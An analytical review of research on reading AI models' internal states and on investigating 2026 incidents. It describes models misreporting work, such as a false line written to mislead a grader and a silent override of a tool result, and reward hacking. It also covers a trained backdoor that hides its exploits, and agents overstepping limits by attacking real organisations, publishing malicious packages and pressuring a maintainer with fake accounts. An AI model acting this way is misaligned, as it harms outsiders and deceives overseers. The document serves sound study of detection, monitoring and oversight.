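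The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

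This suggests that the model was using the information described in the explanation. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so adding the difference may just have made that word more likely, as the researchers acknowledge. The new last word, "mouse", also doesn't rhyme with "grab it". A poet who still meant to rhyme would have replaced "rabbit" with a word like "habit", so the result is weak evidence that the model was committed to rhyming.

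Another case looked like deceit. A user gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus told the user that the answer was 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. It had instructions to report results accurately, and it knew that the user could not see the tool's output.

The explanations suggest that Opus had computed 491 before the tool ran, and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception and something being incorrect only at the token where Opus gave its answer. A plan to deceive should have appeared earlier, so the researchers conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote the number and had not planned to mislead anyone.

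They checked part of this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature inside a network contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the question, and it affected the answer more than the feature for 92 that came from the tool. This confirms that Opus had calculated the answer in advance. The absence of a plan is harder to confirm, because the tool that produces the explanations can miss things. In another test, for example, Opus wrote that it suspected an evaluation, but this suspicion did not appear in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

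In the third case, the instructions before the conversation included a formula that gave a reward for even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus nearly always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. According to the explanations, the model represented that even numbers earned a reward, suspected a test, and was still weighing odd and even answers.

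The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the symbol at the end of the formula, and added the resulting difference to the model's activation at that symbol. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, and all its answers were still numbers. Since "penalty" is not a number, the edit did not work just by making the model repeat a new word. The result is therefore better evidence than the rhyme example that the explanation captured something the model was using.

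The design resembles the outcome devaluation experiments with rats. Opus chose even numbers less once its activations represented them as costly, so its choice seems to have depended on the value of the outcome. This is evidence of a goal but not of a commitment, and the explanations described a model that had not yet decided. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

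A more striking case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Mythos had to complete a programming task without using a macro, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The explanations described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model never wrote that this was its purpose. The false line is itself a reason to suspect deception, and the explanations support that suspicion. But the researchers did not edit the model's representation of the grader to see how its behaviour changed, so we can't tell whether that representation led it to add the line.

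### When the tool makes things up

The verbaliser often gets facts wrong. Researchers can check what it writes about the model's input against the input itself. For example, it wrote that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle that the passage did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations, and found that their rate stayed about the same during training, although the reconstructions improved.

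False claims are usually related to the text, and claims about its general theme are more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appear in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Researchers can delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstructor performs. On average, deleting a true claim hurts performance more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

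All these checks concern claims about the text. Nobody can look up whether Opus really suspected a test, and the verbaliser may be more or less accurate about such things than it is about Korean history. Repetition across tokens is also weaker evidence here, because the verbaliser may have learned to attribute suspicion to any model that reads about a moral dilemma, in which case it would repeat the claim whether or not it was true.

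Independent evidence is therefore more useful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Claims about a model's motives can rarely be checked against evidence outside the model in this way.

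### Whether a model suspects a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

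If Opus did suspect a test, its refusal is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real Kyle. When a model represents internally that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model says so. They can't check the tool's measurement of it directly, because nobody knows what Opus suspected. But they can change something that should make Opus more or less suspicious and see whether the measurement rises or falls accordingly.

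For each conversation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues randomly picked 50 tokens the model had written. Another language model graded the explanations of those tokens, and the researchers counted the conversation as "aware" if at least one explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

The researchers first compared test conversations with real ones, which served as a baseline, much as the brain recordings with no command did. The tool flagged two of 50 real conversations in which people were using Claude to write software, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in ten of the 16 tests, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. Opus said it suspected a test in more than 5% of conversations only in the blackmail test. In that test,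 the tool flagged fewer conversations than the number in which Opus voiced suspicion, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss the few sentences in which it does so.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It used only 50 real conversations, so the true rate of flags in ordinary use could be from about 0.5% to 14%, and a test with a rate just over 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Test questions also look different from ordinary ones. The tool sometimes named a well-known test, and it may have picked up the format of the question without the model representing that it was being tested.

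The researchers next kept the questions the same and changed the model's activations. They first recorded how its activations differed between a prompt that said it was being tested and a similar prompt that did not. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered questions from six tests. Adding it increased the tool's measurements on all six, and subtracting it reduced them. The format of the questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment mainly shows that the tool can detect a representation of being tested that the researchers put there, and a suspicion that the model forms on its own might look different.

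In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to know what it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Each manipulation has a different weakness, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the tool detects evaluation awareness, but not that it measures how strongly a model suspects a test. One flag among 50 explanations is enough to flag a conversation, so even rare mistakes add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 5% of conversations in which the model suspected nothing. Researchers can use the measurements to compare tests, but a result of 20% does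 not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

The researchers could also ask the model whether it thinks a conversation is a test, but it might work out the answer by rereading the conversation, or it might lie. The verbaliser receives only one activation, so it has less information from which to infer the answer. Neither method shows whether the model's suspicion affected its behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to reduce the suspicion and see whether the model behaved worse.

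### Finding a purpose that researchers have put there

Researchers can give a model a hidden purpose themselves, so that they know what an investigation should find. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents describing 52 flaws in the systems that score models during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had AI agents investigate this model with different sets of tools.

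Agents that could talk to the model and use the autoencoder were able to identify the underlying cause without seeing the model's training data. In a typical success, an agent noticed something odd, such as chocolate in a recipe, and found an explanation that linked it to known flaws in the scoring systems. An older tool, which breaks activations into separate features, found features for individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

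The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same invented documents and may have supplied the connection from its own knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. When the researchers trained the verbaliser on a later layer, it often mentioned particular habits but not the scoring systems. An investigator who did not already know the answer might have looked only at that layer and concluded that the model had a collection of strange tastes with no common purpose.

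### Different controls for words and deeds

If a single internal state produces both what a model says about itself and what it does, changing that state should affect both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this on four small models with public weights in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026). The models did two risk-taking tasks. In one, they chose how many cards to turn over, earning more with each card but risking a loss. In the other, they chose how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. They also answered two questionnaires, one about general personality and one about willingness to take particular risks.

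The researchers steered the models by adding a direction, a list of numbers like the concept vectors in the injection experiments. They built directions from four sources and added each one in the same way during questionnaires and tasks. They judged the size of each effect by comparing it with the effects of random directions. The table gives typical effects in standard deviations of those random effects, and the researchers treated anything up to 3.5 as no clear effect.

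| Source of the direction | Effect on the risks the model took | Effect on the risk-taking it reported |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Applying a direction built from descriptions of a risk-taker made the models' self-descriptions bolder but barely changed their choices. A direction built from the models' own choices greatly changed the risks they took, with little effect on how they described themselves. That second direction kept only 7% of its effect on the other task, so it may represent something like "turn over more cards" rather than a general taste for risk.

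Task instructions seemed to affect both what the model said and what it did, but mostly because they also carried superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. Removing these cues from the directions left only 32% of the effect on behaviour.

The researchers then added two directions at once, one that affected behaviour and one that affected self-report. In 91% of combinations, the model's behaviour and self-report shifted the same way. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, the two shifted in opposite ways in 77% of combinations (69% to 89% across the four models). A model's self-report could therefore be cautious while its behaviour became riskier.

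Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that agreement between what a model says and what it does is weak evidence that one mechanism produces both. That seems right for these models, though steering can put a model into states it would never reach by itself. The experiment shows that self-report and behaviour can diverge, but not how often they do. Other models may differ. In Atkinson and colleagues' study, the models that accurately described how they chose relied partly on the same components for choosing and reporting. Together, the studies suggest checking for a shared mechanism in each case before relying on a model's account of its goals.

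### Too few known cases of deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they need to test a deception detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do, which is what they wanted to use the detector to find out.

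One difficulty is that many things deceive without intending to. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever it does. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what her opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably following a learned routine.

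An AI's behaviour can also leave its intentions unclear. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications for another model that made the decisions. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

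Role play creates another difficulty. Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a part in a story that calls for it, but a model playing a dishonest salesman may have no more intention of misleading anyone than an actor has. A prompt can also change what a model believes. A model that reads in its prompt that the capital of France is New York may repeat this, contradicting what it says elsewhere. It is not lying if the prompt has changed what it takes to be true, at least for that conversation.

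Wrong labels can make a useless deception detector look good. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but in 80 of them the model is only role-playing. A detector that recognises only role play would miss all 20 real deceptions but still be credited with catching 80% of the transcripts labelled deceptive.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of intent, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could use the chain of thought to label examples. Smith and colleagues considered this sound for the models of late 2025 but expected it to become less reliable, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its reasoning. Researchers could also train models to deceive, as Anthropic did with the chocolate-loving Haiku, but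 a model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be responding to the name rather than trying to deceive. Finally, they could collect cases from ordinary use, or hope that a detector trained on simple cases will work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues expect all of these approaches to help but none to be enough, partly because researchers would need some real cases to test whether a detector works on them.

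Counterfactual tests seem the most promising way to get better labels. If a model stops making a false statement when the listener already knows the truth, or when the listener's belief no longer affects what the model gains, it was probably making the statement to get the listener to believe it. Each kind of case needs a separate investigation, so good labels will be slow to collect.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a reward by cheating on the task) and describes probes that detect that signal. Researchers can often tell from a model's behaviour that it cheated, which gives them labelled examples for training a probe. Intentions are harder to label, and a signal that accompanies cheating need not be an intention to cheat. It might represent that the task is impossible, or that the tests are easy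 to alter. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in the result.

### How reliable internal monitors are

A company can use a probe or an autoencoder to monitor a model as it works. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, which is shorter than many of the transcripts that auditors need to examine. A probe uses much less compute, but researchers have to decide in advance what it should detect.

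The need for such monitors is growing as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, and that researchers understand little about how well they work or where they fail.

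Anthropic has more access to its models than any outside researcher, and it already runs monitors on its deployed models that are based on tools for turning activations into text. But Lindsey judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

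## Judging a particular act afterwards in courts and AI incident reviews

After a harmful act that nobody stopped in time, a court or incident review may have to work out what the agent intended. It has a single act to examine, done in circumstances nobody controlled, whereas an experimenter can study hundreds of choices and decide in advance what to vary. A court can't repeat the event with one detail changed to see whether the defendant does the same thing. The defendant also knows the accusation by the time he explains himself, so he has a reason to give an innocent account whether or not that account is true.

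### How English courts infer intention

In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. In 1960 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in *DPP v Smith* that a jury could treat a man as intending whatever an ordinary person would have expected his act to cause. Parliament rejected this approach in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, which requires a jury to decide from all the evidence whether the person actually intended or foresaw the result, drawing whatever inferences seem proper. The jury does not have to conclude that he did just because the result was a natural and probable consequence of his act. His own account is part of the evidence, and the jury can believe all, some or none of it.

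*R v Woollin* (1998) concerned a man who lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit something hard and died of a fractured skull. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords ruled this test too broad and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. If a defendant was not aiming at death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if the jurors are sure that such harm was a virtually certain result of his act, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he realised this.

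Lawyers disagree about whether such foresight is a kind of intention or only evidence of one. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated foresight as evidence, though it thought the difference was small. Either way, a jury can find that someone intended to kill even if he was not committed to bringing about a death. For example, a man who keeps pumping water that he knows is poisoned could be guilty of murder even if he only wanted his wages.

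Suppose the nephew who wanted his aunt's house gives her far too much of her sleeping medicine, and she dies. He says he misread the label. The prosecution shows that he was in debt and stood to inherit the house. This motive makes murder somewhat more likely, but many heirs are in debt and very few kill anyone. He had also looked up the fatal dose the night before, which is stronger evidence of murder. He might have done that to avoid an accident, but someone that careful would be less likely to misread the label.

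After she died, he told the doctor that she had taken only her usual dose. He may have lied because he had killed her deliberately, or because he was horrified by his mistake. Since *R v Lucas* (1981), judges have warned juries that people also lie out of shame or panic, or to support a defence that is true. He had also waited two hours to call an ambulance after finding he couldn't wake her. Panic might explain this too, so the lie and the delay are not two independent pieces of evidence. But panic after the event cannot explain the search the night before, which an innocent account must also explain.

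A jury must be sure before it convicts, so if it thinks the defendant probably meant to kill the victim but might have made a mistake, it has to acquit him of murder. The burden of proof therefore lets a court reach a verdict even when it can't establish what the defendant intended. People who review an AI incident have no such rule, but they don't have to reach a verdict and can report how uncertain they are.

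### A model that said the internet was simulated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were mostly operational failures, and that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdrew that explanation. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

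The most serious of these incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had set up the test incorrectly. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies checking new packages.

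The investigators considered whether the model had made an honest mistake, whether it had cared too little about the difference between a real and a simulated target, and whether its drive to finish the task had distorted its reasoning. They also looked for a purpose beyond the task and found none. The model had not tried to hide what it did.

At least on the surface, the model's chain of thought supports the view that it made an honest mistake. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. At one point it wrote that part of the PyPI website "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package to the real site would be wrong. It then decided it was fairly confident the site was simulated, and carried on.

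To see whether the evidence justified this confidence, the investigators showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately. These copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the output as real about 1% of the time, described it as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and otherwise ignored the question. This suggests that the context had biased the model. But some of the difference may have been reasonable, because the model's instructions had said there was no internet access, and the copies saw the output without that context.

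The model's answers to questions are harder to explain as an honest mistake. The investigators paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might about 88% of the time. By the time it published, it almost never did, although it had seen more evidence that the internet was real. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%). When it admitted some chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

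The investigators then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as without those signs. But when they added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet, it never tried to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

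The model seems to have carried on as long as it had some excuse. It often continued after admitting that its target might be real, so it did not need to believe firmly in the simulation. It was not simply indifferent to whether the target was real, though, because it abandoned its route once there was no doubt. In English law, this would be closer to recklessness than to an intention to harm outsiders. Under *R v G* (2003), a person is reckless if he is aware of a risk and takes it when that is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about.

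A simpler explanation is that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing. When the investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this tendency "momentum" and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning.

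The investigators could not establish from the model's activations what it believed. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, on 234 actions where the model had called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that something was real. This figure would be more informative if we knew how often the tool gives such descriptions for systems that really are simulated. The tool also described the model as "building a justification for continuing" in some of its answers to questions. But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic treats these readings as weak evidence that the model's words did not fully reflect its internal state.

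### A target that the model called a persona

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar incident in its own tests in July 2026, but this time the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. According to the institute's report, which Willison (2026) quotes, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

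The model had called its targets "personas", which suggests that it took them for characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when AISI first disclosed the incident, it did not know how far the model had believed this. The test itself may also have encouraged the behaviour. Cyber Daily reports AISI's view that its incorrectly configured challenges, which had no apparent solution, pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas.

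Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether a mistake about the maintainer explained the attack. During long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

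With about four additions, the model began to say more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A model that recognises harm when asked about it may not have considered harm while it was working, so its answer doesn't show that it knew it was harming someone and didn't care. Similarly, a defendant who agrees in court that his act was obviously dangerous has not shown that he thought about the danger at the time. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to answer such questions well without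 having the same effect on how it carries out long tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check this.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. Every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been bad at reasoning, we would expect some of its mistakes to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to complete the task, though they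 say this is difficult to establish.

Their investigation relied heavily on what models wrote in their reasoning and in their answers to questions. It therefore gives good evidence that the stated belief didn't control the attack, but much weaker evidence about what did.

### What a rerun can show

If investigators have kept the model and a record of its inputs and outputs, they can restart it from the moment before the act, change the information it is given and see what it does, hundreds of times over. A court cannot do this with a defendant. Investigators can also run the original record through the model again to get almost exactly the activations it had at the time.

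The clearest use of this was in another incident that Anthropic investigated. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real, but said that attacking it was part of the exercise. The investigators reran the model with different evidence added to the record.

| What the investigators added | Runs with any action against the real company | Runs with more aggressive action |
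|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note to the model that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, but signs that the attack was unauthorised changed it a lot. The behaviour therefore seems to have depended on whether the model thought it had permission. The final row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a direct prohibition is also an instruction, which a model might obey whatever it had believed before. The notice on the company's system is a better test because it came from the target.

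Reruns can also show that an act was less typical than it seemed. An unreleased Anthropic model, which had broken into other organisations' systems, eventually recognised a company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. When investigators reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. Someone who read only the original transcript might have wrongly credited it with a firm principle.

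The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, the chance of it stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. If the runs that continued past the first ten actions would keep going each time, the chance could stay close to 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. When the investigators replaced the real company's name with an invented one, the model never stopped, so recognising a real company probably contributed to its decision to stop.

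A rerun may still differ from the original event. Another model usually has to simulate the outside world's responses, which may be unconvincing. Each rerun also begins after the model has already taken harmful steps, which may make further harmful steps more likely. A sentence that investigators insert may also change more than one belief, as in the experiment where GPT-4 refused to translate a text after the user added that he already understood it. Even a perfect set of reruns would show only how often, and under what conditions, a model in that position acts in a certain way, not which thought led to the original act.

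Reruns are also harder to interpret when the question is whether a model believed its surroundings were simulated, because a rerun is itself a simulation. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of AISI's simulated tests that its tools were returning invented results. Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their reruns of the incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

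The same difficulty affects comparisons with newer models. In 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the two newer models about 30%. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different acts, but the gap between 1% and 30% shows how much a rate can depend on test design. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic hypothesises that better training improved the newer models' behaviour, while the AISI researchers could not rule out that these models had just become better at recognising when their conduct was being tested.

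### Companies that investigate their own models

Anthropic sells the models it investigated. It chose which questions to ask, it decides what to publish, and only it can read these models' activations without special arrangements. Its first account was also more flattering than its later one. It did publish the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so others can check its reading of the model's words, and it has signed an agreement for METR, the evaluation group, to investigate independently. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

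AISI's findings about Mythos 5 agree with Anthropic's on the main points, which makes both more credible. But the two teams shared and discussed their results as they worked, and AISI was investigating a failure in its own tests.

Some commentators suspect that companies publicise such incidents to advertise how powerful their models are. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who sees no conspiracy and thinks OpenAI tried and failed to turn its incident into good publicity. A company could gain both from exaggerating what its model can do and from playing down what the model was trying to do, so we can't tell from either suspicion which way a particular report is biased.

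METR has also reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings. In that part, Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company has since announced for independent evaluators, so they could judge its argument but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues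 made minor changes in response to its comments and did not change their conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

### Talking apes and scheming machines

A year before these incidents, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) warned their field against reading too much into striking transcripts. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compared research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

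In one of those attempts, a chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. The researchers in these attempts had raised some of the apes almost as their own children and hoped to make a historic discovery. They collected impressive examples without working out how often such signs would occur by chance.

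The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, and he recorded and counted everything Nim signed. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Terrace proposed that apes make signs more or less at random until they get what they want, a more mundane explanation that other researchers had not ruled out.

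Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers with a stake in it, reliance on anecdotes, and no clear theory of what would count as scheming or what else could explain the behaviour. In one well-known experiment, a model's instructions told it to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then read that its developers wanted something else, and sometimes disabled an oversight system. It may just have been following its instructions. The researchers also took the model's chain of thought as showing what it understood, though such reports may be unreliable. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems might scheme, and think the danger is serious enough to require better evidence, with proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want" or "know".

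The 2026 incidents partly address this. The models attacked real organisations, though nobody had told them to succeed at all costs or given them the role of a villain. The incidents also don't have to remain anecdotes. Anthropic argues in a separate set of case studies that concrete cases give researchers something to measure, and the investigators of these incidents counted how often the behaviour occurred, changed one thing at a time and compared several models. Terrace similarly replaced stories about Nim with a full record. Anyone who had waited for a settled theory of scheming before studying such cases would have missed a real danger.

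But the better evidence doesn't show scheming. Models may have pursued their assigned tasks in unauthorised ways, but Anthropic found no hidden goal and no attempt to evade oversight in the incidents it assessed in September. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 did deceive people with its fake accounts, but it was trying to get code accepted, not to hide its aims from the people running the test. Momentum explains much of the behaviour without any secret plan, and it is the kind of mundane explanation that Terrace would have looked for. So Summerfield and colleagues were right that researchers need to say exactly what they are claiming, even though the behaviour was dangerous under the mundane explanation too.

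Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm twice as often when told that its operators would not read the answer, which is the closest any finding comes to showing concealment. The effect was small in absolute terms, and a "private note" may just invite a more candid style. To test whether the model was hiding something, researchers could ask the same question, privately and openly, in runs where it had done nothing wrong. If privacy led it to report imaginary risks more often by the same amount, then privacy probably changed only the model's style.
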